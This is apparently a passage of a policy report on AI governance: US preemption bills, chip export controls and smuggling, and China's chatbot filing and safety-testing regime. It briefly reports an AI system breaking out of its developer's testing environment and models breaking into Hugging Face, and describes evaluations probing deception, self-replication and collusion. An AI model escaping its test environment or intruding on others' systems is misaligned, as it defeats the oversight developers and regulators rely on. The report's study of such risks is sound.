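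Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Institute for Law & AI called it the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it as written, and wanted narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. The $50 million revenue requirement would also exclude a well-funded company that trained a frontier model but had no products on sale.

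Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. One sponsor, Scott Franklin, explained in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that the bill bases coverage on how much a company invests in AI research and development. This is a better measure than revenue of who can build a dangerous model. Another sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and argued that companies should not keep such incidents private.

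The FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect children, set rules for businesses that use AI and decide what AI their own agencies buy.

Other members of Congress have proposed stronger powers. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill, introduced after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of catastrophic harm. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI.

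That month, some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. By early December, Congress had passed none of these bills. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and Trahan has already proposed changing the FRONTIER Act to "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force.

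### Does a patchwork slow developers?

Supporters of preemption argue that fifty sets of rules would waste developers' time and favour large companies that can afford many lawyers. They also think weapons and cyberattacks are national concerns. Federal agencies hold classified information about those threats that a state emergency office lacks, and a model released in one state is usually available in all of them. Supporters also object on democratic grounds that if California's rules shape how a company develops its models everywhere, people in Texas live with rules they had no part in choosing.

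So far, though, the state frontier laws are not much of a patchwork. California, New York and Illinois use the same compute threshold and require similar frameworks and reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws "substantially harmonized" and says they have created a national standard in practice. A developer can mostly comply with all three by reporting emergencies within California's 24-hour limit and other incidents within 72 hours, and by hiring an auditor for Illinois. It would still have some separate paperwork, such as New York's ownership filings.

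Companies were already doing much of this work. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the modest state bills that mirrored industry practice became law while the stricter ones failed. Anthropic was the first AI developer to support the Illinois bill, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Its support is evidence against the claim that such laws seriously slow the leading developers. It doesn't prove that the law is easy to follow, since a company may support a law in the hope that it will burden competitors more.

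The patchwork argument is stronger for other kinds of AI law than for frontier laws. States disagree much more about discrimination, chatbots and automated decisions, and laws on those subjects can apply to small businesses that only use AI. Frontier laws could also diverge as more states pass them. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) already describes an emerging patchwork, and the Illinois audit requirement does add to developers' duties. These are good reasons for Congress to set common definitions and deadlines, but they don't justify a moratorium that would have removed the duties altogether.

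### What would remain without the state laws

Opponents of preemption warn that it would leave developers with no safety duties. The 2025 moratorium would nearly have done so. Developers would still have faced ordinary lawsuits, and those selling in Europe would have had to follow the AI Act, but no American law would have required them to publish a safety framework or report a dangerous incident. Federal testing was voluntary then and still is. Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, rules out a licensing requirement.

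The same warning is much less convincing against the FRONTIER Act, which would create federal duties in the areas where it limits the states. Those duties could even be stronger than the states', especially on audits. But Congress may set a standard and then fail to update it. Illinois added audits less than a year after California passed its law. Under a fixed national rule, a state that noticed a new kind of incident could not require developers to report it. Any new requirement would have to come from Congress or the commerce secretary.

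Floor preemption would let states keep improving their laws, but developers would lose much of the uniformity they want. If Congress adopted the June draft's general 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, New York's 72-hour rule would still apply because it is more protective. If Congress also required audits every six months, Illinois's yearly audit requirement would presumably be preempted. New York's ownership filings would be harder to classify because the June draft contained nothing similar, so a court or agency would have to decide whether they count as more protective.

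Some state officials support a national law. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to create a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). Much of the remaining dispute is therefore about whether state laws should end before federal rules begin, and how strong those rules should be. Congress could avoid a gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one begins. It would also need to fund federal oversight. If developers sent their incident reports to CAISI and it had too few staff to investigate them, there would be less oversight than before, even with a uniform rule.

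## Export controls in the US plan and in practice

The White House wanted fewer rules for American AI developers but stricter controls on exports of the chips they train on. Under the third pillar of its plan, the United States would keep advanced chips from its adversaries and sell American AI to nearly everyone else. The Commerce Department can enforce such controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so they bind companies, unlike the plan's testing measures.

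### How chip controls work

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which exports need a licence and can refuse one. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) traces the present chip controls to October 2022. BIS has since expanded them intermittently to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use for frontier models. An exporter has to consider how powerful the chip is, where it is going, who owns the buyer and what the buyer will do with it.

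BIS measures a chip's power as "total processing performance", or TPP. This is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip handles. For the H200, made by the American company Nvidia, this gives:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The rules BIS issued in 2023 placed the strictest controls on chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more. Nvidia's H20 has a total of about 2,400. According to Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, Nvidia designed the chip specifically to meet the American limits.

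The licence requirement covers shipments to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and to companies based there, wherever they operate. Other controls depend on the exporter's "knowledge" of how the buyer will use the chips. In export law, that includes awareness that a use is highly probable, so a seller can't escape the rule by ignoring obvious signs. After a sale, officials can carry out end-use checks, visiting the buyer to see whether the chips are where they should be.

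Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, so a rule that applied only to goods leaving American ports would not cover them. The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends US controls to certain foreign-made goods that rely on American technology, software or factory equipment, as nearly every advanced chip does. A company in Singapore that sends a Taiwanese-made H200 to Shanghai therefore needs an American licence.

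Export controls are a form of oversight because they affect who can build an advanced system, and officials can see from licence applications where large numbers of chips are going. But they don't regulate how anyone builds or tests a model. A Chinese laboratory needs the same licence whether it is careful or reckless, while an American developer can buy 100,000 chips at home without a licence.

### What the plan proposed

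The plan's best-known export measure is location verification, the use of technical means to check where a chip is. The Commerce Department, the White House science office and the National Security Council would work with industry to "explore" using it to keep chips out of "countries of concern". That wording commits them to very little, but TimesLIVE (2025) reported that legislators from both parties applauded the idea.

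The Commerce Department would also work with the intelligence agencies to find out where smugglers divert chips. It could then carry out more end-use checks in the highest-risk countries, especially those where BIS has no export control officer. Using intelligence this way is sensible because inspectors can only visit data centres that the government knows about. The White House set no target number of checks and no budget for them.

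A third measure in the plan is for the Commerce Department to "develop" export controls on components, or "sub-systems", of the machines that make chips, with no deadline. The United States and its allies control exports of the main machines but leave many of their components uncontrolled. A Chinese company that cannot buy a complete machine may therefore still be able to buy parts to build one.

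American controls on chipmaking equipment work poorly if a Dutch or Japanese company can sell China what an American one can't. The White House therefore wants allies to adopt US controls and not "backfill", meaning take over the sales that American companies give up. If allies backfill, it proposes using the Foreign Direct Product Rule and secondary tariffs, which penalise a country for its dealings with another. Such pressure can work quickly, but it also gives foreign manufacturers a reason to remove American parts from their products. The State Department would also lead a plan for a global AI alliance, and the government would seek agreements among smaller groups of countries rather than rely only on large treaty bodies.

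The alliance is also meant to be a market for US AI exports. The White House offers the "full AI technology stack", from chips and models to applications and standards, to every country willing to join. Groups of companies would propose export packages, and the Commerce Department would choose among them. Davis Polk, another law firm, lists the agencies that would help, including the State Department and the Export-Import Bank, which finances sales abroad.

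The White House presents the export deals as a way to stop allies from becoming dependent on Chinese technology. The deals would have to meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards", but the White House does not define these. None of the alliance measures requires buyers to report serious AI incidents or share test results with CAISI, although the White House could have included such conditions.

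### From the diffusion rule to the rule on remote access

When the White House published its plan, the United States had no settled policy on chip sales to most of the world. In January 2025 the Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers, required licences worldwide and controlled exports of some model weights. Industry and several allies protested, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The plan did not contain a replacement. BIS did not formally remove the rule until November 2026, and Morrison Foerster describes uncertainty in the meantime about which parts still applied. The control on model weights has also been removed.

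The repeal came in a new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026 and deals mainly with remote access. A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may be able to rent one in a data centre elsewhere and use it over the internet. Representative Michael Lawler told Congress that this gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The House passed Lawler's bill on remote access, but BIS acted before the bill became law.

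The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that supplies a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. It also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau considers the risk of diversion unusually high.

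| Buyer | Before the rule | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre in Shanghai | Licence | Licence |
| The Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company | Licence | Licence |
| A Malaysian company with only local customers | No licence | Licence |
| A French company that rents a lot of computing power to a Chinese one | Disputed | Licence |
| An American company's data centre in Malaysia, with no Chinese customers | No licence | No licence, but the exporter must report the sale |

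The French example is disputed because BIS also makes claims about whether similar earlier arrangements were legal, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in one data centre or in several that work as a unit. That is about 760 H200s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

At 40% of peak performance, 760 H200s would take just over a year to perform 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and more than ten years to reach 10^26. A Chinese company could still use that many chips to adapt an existing model or run it for customers. It could also rent chips in several unconnected data centres, though training one model across them would be difficult.

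Data centres that already supply Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, because it does not consider them the same kind of threat. It also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls, which is similar to the pressure the plan puts on allies.

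The rule shows how quickly the executive branch can act when it already has the power. The Commerce Department used the 2018 Act to skip the notice and comment that usually come before a rule takes effect (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, while the rule is in force. BIS's reasons for the rule include the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyberattacks. CAISI tests American models for some of the same dangers, but only if their developers agree.

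### Selling the H20 and H200 to China

In the plan, the White House calls for denying adversaries access to advanced computing power. In practice, the administration has been inconsistent about selling chips to China. It halted exports of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, the month the plan came out. It then agreed that Nvidia and AMD could sell such chips in exchange for 15% of the revenue. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2025) contrasts this deal with the stricter controls in the plan.

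In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has more than six times the TPP of the H20. This time the government's share was 25%. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the chips would pass through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect its share as a tariff. The detour may have had a legal purpose, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

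These payments are hard to justify on security grounds. If an H200 would help China build a dangerous system, it would do so whether or not Nvidia had paid the government. Revenue from approved sales also gives the government a reason to approve more of them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. The report doesn't show that revenue was the motive.

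Kessler told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China was refusing most deliveries. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China let in the first chips for ByteDance and Tencent in August. The American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 H200s, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. A company using all 100,000 together at 40% of their peak speed could perform 10^26 training operations in about a month.

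In its third quarter, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them and had excluded such sales from its forecast, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The US government still allows H200 exports case by case. It decided what Nvidia could sell, but China and then Nvidia had more influence on how many chips arrived.

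### Smuggling and location verification

Smugglers can also get chips into China without a licence. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026), relaying American reporting. If the charges are accurate, the goods in this one case were worth slightly more than Nvidia's licensed sales for a quarter.

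A more prominent case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia for chips, some of which may have ended up in China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head, but returned by the end of the month. House Democrats have asked for records to find out whether officials mishandled the diversion investigation (EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026)).

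Location verification could make smuggling harder. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so if the reply takes a thousandth of a second, the chip is at most 150 km away:

300,000 km per second × 0.001 seconds ÷ 2 = 150 km

A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can make it seem closer only by copying the secret key that identifies the chip and answering from somewhere else. Accuracy is about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily good enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but the method wouldn't reveal that a chip in Malaysia was training a model for a company in Beijing.

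Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia had already tied official partner status in the region to participation in a monitoring programme. Nvidia went further on 30 November 2026. It will require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its free tracking software, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. It has given no start date. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that a new head of compliance will report to Huang and the board. This requirement to use tracking software is useful, but Nvidia can drop it and has a commercial interest in keeping its customers.

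The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, two months before the plan, would make security checks compulsory. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, recalls Nvidia's representatives telling him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account. Some of the bill's supporters also have commercial interests. According to Sputnik, three companies that wrote to Congress in favour of the bill develop tracking technology.

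The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. The department could choose signals from the chip itself or settle for periodic inspections or company statements. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), written by a non-lawyer, points out that a data centre that knows when inspectors will come can move chips in or out beforehand, so visits should be random or at very short notice. Company statements would be weaker still, and the White House itself rejected "voluntary attestation" as a way to enforce its rule on DNA orders.

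### Three bills in the defence package

By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last whose approval they needed and gave it on 3 December. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes the other two:

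- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months. It would also cover remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Allies would have 150 days to align their own controls.

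The MATCH Act would put into law the pressure on allies that the White House plan described. It would be expensive for ASML, which expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Negotiators softened the bill so that companies would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than face a complete ban.

The AI Overwatch Act would limit the president's freedom to make deals like those on the H20 and H200. A similar proposal failed in 2025 after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. This time, former congressman Tiahrt argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that legislators should leave chip controls out of the defence bill to avoid harming the industry. China objects that the measures threaten global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). None of the three bills had become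 law by 4 December.

### Do the controls slow Chinese developers?

Technopolis reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, but the evidence is thin because it does not describe those signs. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer it quotes, suggests that the training may have happened in data centres outside China. If the report is right, the controls had a large gap until at least November 2026.

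The controls may still have an effect despite leaks. Smuggling chips and renting them abroad both take money and effort, and Chinese developers would have little reason to do either if they could buy equally good chips at home. The controls may also affect how widely China can use a model more than whether it can train one. A company with limited computing power might train a strong model but be unable to run millions of copies of it.

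The gap between Chinese and American models is an imperfect measure of how well export controls work. In the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, the gap between leading open-weight models, including Chinese ones, and closed models has narrowed since 2025. Licensed H200 sales probably did not cause that narrowing, since hardly any of the chips had reached China by mid-July 2026. But nobody knows how large the gap would have been without controls. Chinese developers may also have narrowed it through better methods, or by training on the outputs of American models, which chip controls do little to prevent.

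### Dependence or a longer lead

Huang has argued for years that the United States should sell chips to China, and has called giving up that market "a disservice to our country". On this view, Chinese developers who build their software around American chips will find it hard to switch, and the sales pay for American research, while refusing to sell gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market in which to improve. The White House similarly warns that allies will turn to America's rivals if their demand is not met.

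Chip sales can make China dependent on American technology only if Beijing permits enough of them, and China's government does not want its companies to be dependent. It refused most H200s even when Washington allowed them. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher, told Technopolis that it would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on Nvidia's superior ones. The argument still has some merit, because Chinese companies evidently want American chips. The financial argument for sales is also weaker than it looks. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the remote access rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, but Colette Kress, then Nvidia's acting chief executive, expected demand for newer chips elsewhere to protect total revenue.

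Opponents of chip sales to China want to preserve the American lead. Without it, tests of American models could not give the government the early warning promised in the plan. If CAISI finds that a new American model can attack power grids, a one-year lead leaves more time to fix the grids than a four-month lead. Selling China enough H200s to train a frontier model could shorten that time. Export controls can preserve some of it without China's agreement or CAISI access to Chinese developers' unreleased models.

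The effect of the extra time on safety depends on how Americans use it. Export controls do not require American developers to use any of their lead for testing, and the government could waste it by leaving CAISI short of staff. The controls may also make it harder to agree with China on common precautions, such as preserving models whose reasoning people can read. These are reasons to combine controls with domestic safety rules and talks with China rather than to sell the chips, because selling them would not make American developers more careful either.

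Renting out chips is a compromise that neither side emphasises. A company cannot take back a chip it has sold, but a data centre operator can cut off a customer and see how much computing power the customer uses. BIS could license some rentals to Chinese companies on condition that the operator reports large training runs. Its new rule already allows case-by-case decisions, though BIS wrote it to limit Chinese access, not to learn how safely Chinese companies develop their models.

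## China's plans and its system of filing and security assessment

A chatbot must pass a government security assessment before a company can offer it to the public in China. No American or British law requires this of developers. The Chinese government designed the procedure in 2023 mainly to control what chatbots say. Its plans since 2025 give more attention to severe risks, including loss of control, but testing for those risks remains mostly voluntary.

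### Filing before launch

The filing and security assessment procedure is based on the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. Seven agencies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the Measures. They are binding on companies and cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not cover models that a company is still developing or uses only internally.

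Any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing with the CAC. In practice this includes every general chatbot. The company assesses its own service or hires someone to do it. It then sends the report to the CAC's provincial office, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and the rules its staff followed when labelling training data. Provincial officials test the model themselves and pass the application to Beijing. If the CAC accepts it, the service goes on a public list, which had 346 entries by the end of March 2025. A business that builds on a model already on the list usually only has to register with its local office.

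A company that fails the filing process cannot lawfully launch its service. After launch, officials can still inspect the service, make the company explain its training data and algorithms, and suspend the service if the company breaks the rules.

### The content standard

The detailed tests come from TC260, a national committee that writes cybersecurity standards. It published them in February 2024, and a national standard with the same approach took over in November 2025. The 2024 version lists 31 risks in five groups:

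- violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion or damaging the country's image
- discrimination
- commercial wrongs, such as infringing copyright
- violations of personal rights, such as privacy
- inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive uses, such as medical advice

A company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. Assessors also draw at least 300 questions from a separate bank of questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of those. Finally, they draw 300 questions that it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, culture and politics, and it may refuse no more than 5% of them. Without this last test, a model could do very well by refusing everything.

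These pass rates suit ordinary content moderation. A model can pass even if it gives 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and answers 15 of the 300 questions it should have refused. Fifteen offensive jokes would do little damage, but one working method for making a nerve agent could do serious harm, even if the model refused the other 285 questions.

The standard also measures the wrong thing for catastrophic risks, because assessors test only the finished service with its safeguards in place. The 2024 version tells companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself, write malicious software or help make biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no test questions or pass rate for any of these.

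Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. They must add one label that people can see or hear and another in the file's metadata, where platforms can check for it. Labeling helps against fraud and fake news but has little to do with dangerous capabilities.

The CAC continues to add binding rules on harms to users. In April 2026, it and four other agencies issued a regulation on AI companions and similar services, which took effect on 15 July. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* finds the final version softer overall than the draft but stricter on protecting children.

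The content rules have a clear political purpose. The campaign group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) cites a July 2026 report which found that Chinese standards treat departures from Communist Party-approved narratives as a security risk, so companies restrict or remove such content before anyone sees it. When a Chinese official calls a model "safe", this may therefore partly mean that it avoids forbidden subjects.

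### Four plans and what they require

The Chinese government issued three policy documents on AI within eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and in March 2026 it included AI safety in its new five-year plan.

| Document | Issued by | Whom it binds | Testing | Loss of control | Emergency response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | World AI Conference in Shanghai | Nobody | A system for testing and evaluating risks | Controllability as a general aim | Shared threat information and response mechanisms |
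| "AI Plus" opinions, August 2025 | State Council | Ministries and local governments | Assessment in advance, better filing | Not named | Monitoring, early warning and response |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | TC260 and the national computer emergency team | Nobody | Technical advice for each stage of a system's life | A guiding principle | Information sharing and response |
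| Five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 | National People's Congress | Government bodies | Filing and security assessment | Not named | Monitoring, early warning and response |

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, was released at a conference three days after the White House published its own plan. It calls AI "an international public good" and appeals for global solidarity, whereas the White House sought dominance. It also supports cross-border open-source communities. The plan is a diplomatic document, and most of its measures depend on other governments agreeing to them.

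The plan's most concrete result so far is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed at the same conference. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 Chinese lawmakers ratified the agreement to establish it, though ratification does not give the organisation staff to test AI systems. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, and other departments had issued a further plan for international cooperation in July, covering eight areas that include data, computing power and open-source development.

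"AI Plus" has much more force at home. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) instructs every ministry and province to spread AI through the economy, with AI agents and smart devices in use across more than 70% of it by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Its short safety passage lists the risks as models that nobody can explain, invented answers and algorithmic discrimination. Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy* notes that the State Council also wants progress on AI legislation and better security assessment and filing, with stricter rules for riskier uses. The State Council strongly supports open-source AI and sets no safety test for it.

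### Loss of control enters the frameworks

Of the four documents, Framework 2.0 covers severe risks in the most detail. TC260 wrote it under the CAC's guidance. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, find that it shows growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. They stress that the framework is not a binding regulation, but it may indicate which technical standards, and possibly regulations, will come next.

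TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 includes a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control that was not in the 2024 version. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the change a "major leap", China Daily reports. He wrote on the CAC's website that the aim now includes protecting the long-term survival of humanity. The regulator published this, so the idea is evidently respectable in official circles. The framework, which developers can ignore without penalty, also sorts risks into five levels of severity. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, it gives specific advice for each stage from development to use.

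The CAC may prefer to work this way. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the regulator keeps its influence over AI through TC260's yearly updates while issuing fewer binding rules of its own. Standards are faster to revise than laws, and Chinese officials have already turned a TC260 document, the content standard, into a filing requirement.

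TC260 released the newest version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, in September 2026. Its preface warns that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own improvement, and that people need to watch whether the technology could develop faster than they can foresee or control, or in a direction they did not choose. It also describes AI-assisted cyberattacks as increasingly automated and large in scale. An appendix sets out how to manage the risks of agents. But TC260 still calls promoting AI innovation the first task of governance.

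President Xi Jinping had used the phrase "loss of control" about AI that July, apparently for the first time in public. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* warns against reading too much into the phrase. It says Xi probably meant AI systems running amok, but it isn't clear that China's leaders worry about alignment as Western safety researchers understand it. Xi did distinguish "inherent" risks, those within the technology, from secondary ones, which may mean he is also concerned about flaws in the models themselves. TC260's framework uses the same distinction.

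### The five-year plan

A five-year plan influences budgets, regulatory agendas and officials' careers, so a sentence in it can matter more than a chapter in a voluntary framework. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) examines all 30 mentions of AI in the new plan and finds far more on safety than in the previous plan, which referred only briefly to safety technology. It appeared in AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that also evaluates models.

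Most of that material is about strengthening existing measures. The government will improve algorithm registration, security assessments, laws and ethics guidelines, and manage risks throughout an AI system's life. The wording on monitoring, early warning and emergency response closely follows remarks Xi made to the Politburo in April 2025. The plan's only examples of risks are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. It does not mention weapons or loss of control, although it calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development", using a Chinese term that could also mean general-purpose AI.

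The plan discusses jobs repeatedly and promises to monitor AI's effect on employment and retrain workers. China's 2017 plan also put jobs first among the risks. At the March meetings, Premier Li Qiang made the clearest statement on open models, saying in his yearly work report that Chinese models led the global open-source ecosystem and pledging further support.

In autumn 2025 China introduced a standard for responding to AI incidents, according to AI Safety in China. It lists incident types and four levels of severity. The standard gives companies and officials common terms, but it doesn't prove that they could handle a serious incident. At the March 2026 meetings Miao Wei, a former industry minister, proposed an emergency mechanism involving several departments and regular drills. Even one drill would teach officials who have never practised shutting down a dangerous system more than the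 list of severity levels would.

### Who tests for frontier risks

China has no single equivalent of the British institute. The closest in name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. It is a network of existing universities, laboratories and state institutes, not a testing laboratory. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to a small group of Chinese scientists who began raising concerns in the late 2010s and gained standing at home after senior figures took part in the Bletchley summit. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls the association "potentially a kernel of important things to come", since other Chinese efforts on catastrophic risk were barely developed. Geopolitechs expected the new international organisation to replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety diplomacy.

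The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, runs a voluntary assessment programme for companies. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests in June and July 2026, after which CAICT would issue certificates and publish results. One of the five categories includes the safety of models that write code, and CAICT had already tested 15 open-source models of this kind from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI.

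CAICT compared Chinese and foreign safety benchmarks and found that they use similar methods but test for different things, according to AI Safety in China. Foreign evaluators focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese evaluators focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values. This is strong evidence about the state of Chinese testing in late 2025, because CAICT, a state think tank, had no obvious reason to exaggerate the difference.

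Chinese testers have since begun to close this gap. AI Safety in China reported in 2026 that a large state-backed testing institution had expanded its benchmark to include frontier risks and agents, and that China's main AI standards body had set up a working group on AI safety. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) described a state-led benchmark for large models, though the concerns it addresses include less severe ones, such as data leaks and invented answers.

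The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, goes furthest in assessing the dangers of AI models. It tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and it tests for manipulation, deception, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research and collusion between AI systems. For each danger it sets a "yellow line", an early warning that calls for stronger protections, and a "red line", at which a developer should suspend development or deployment. In its published results, some models crossed yellow lines but none crossed a red one. The red lines resemble the thresholds in Western companies' safety frameworks, but the laboratory has no power to enforce them.

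Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both China and the United States, the people who know most about testing frontier models often work outside the agencies with authority, which lack specialists of their own. In China, the CAC can block a chatbot, but its provincial officials are used to checking answers about politics, which prepares them poorly for judging a virology protocol.

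### An evaluation of DeepSeek

The fullest recent Chinese evaluation is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published on 26 November. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the work, but the fee was agreed beforehand and the company had no say in the tests or findings. Concordia AI tested the model through its API, without access to its internals, in five areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It ran the model with and without additional guardrails and compared it with its predecessor, two other Chinese models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

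The model's dangerous capabilities were weaker than those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It outperformed human experts or other human baselines on some biology benchmarks, and it could help users fix problems in laboratory work or interpret DNA sequences.

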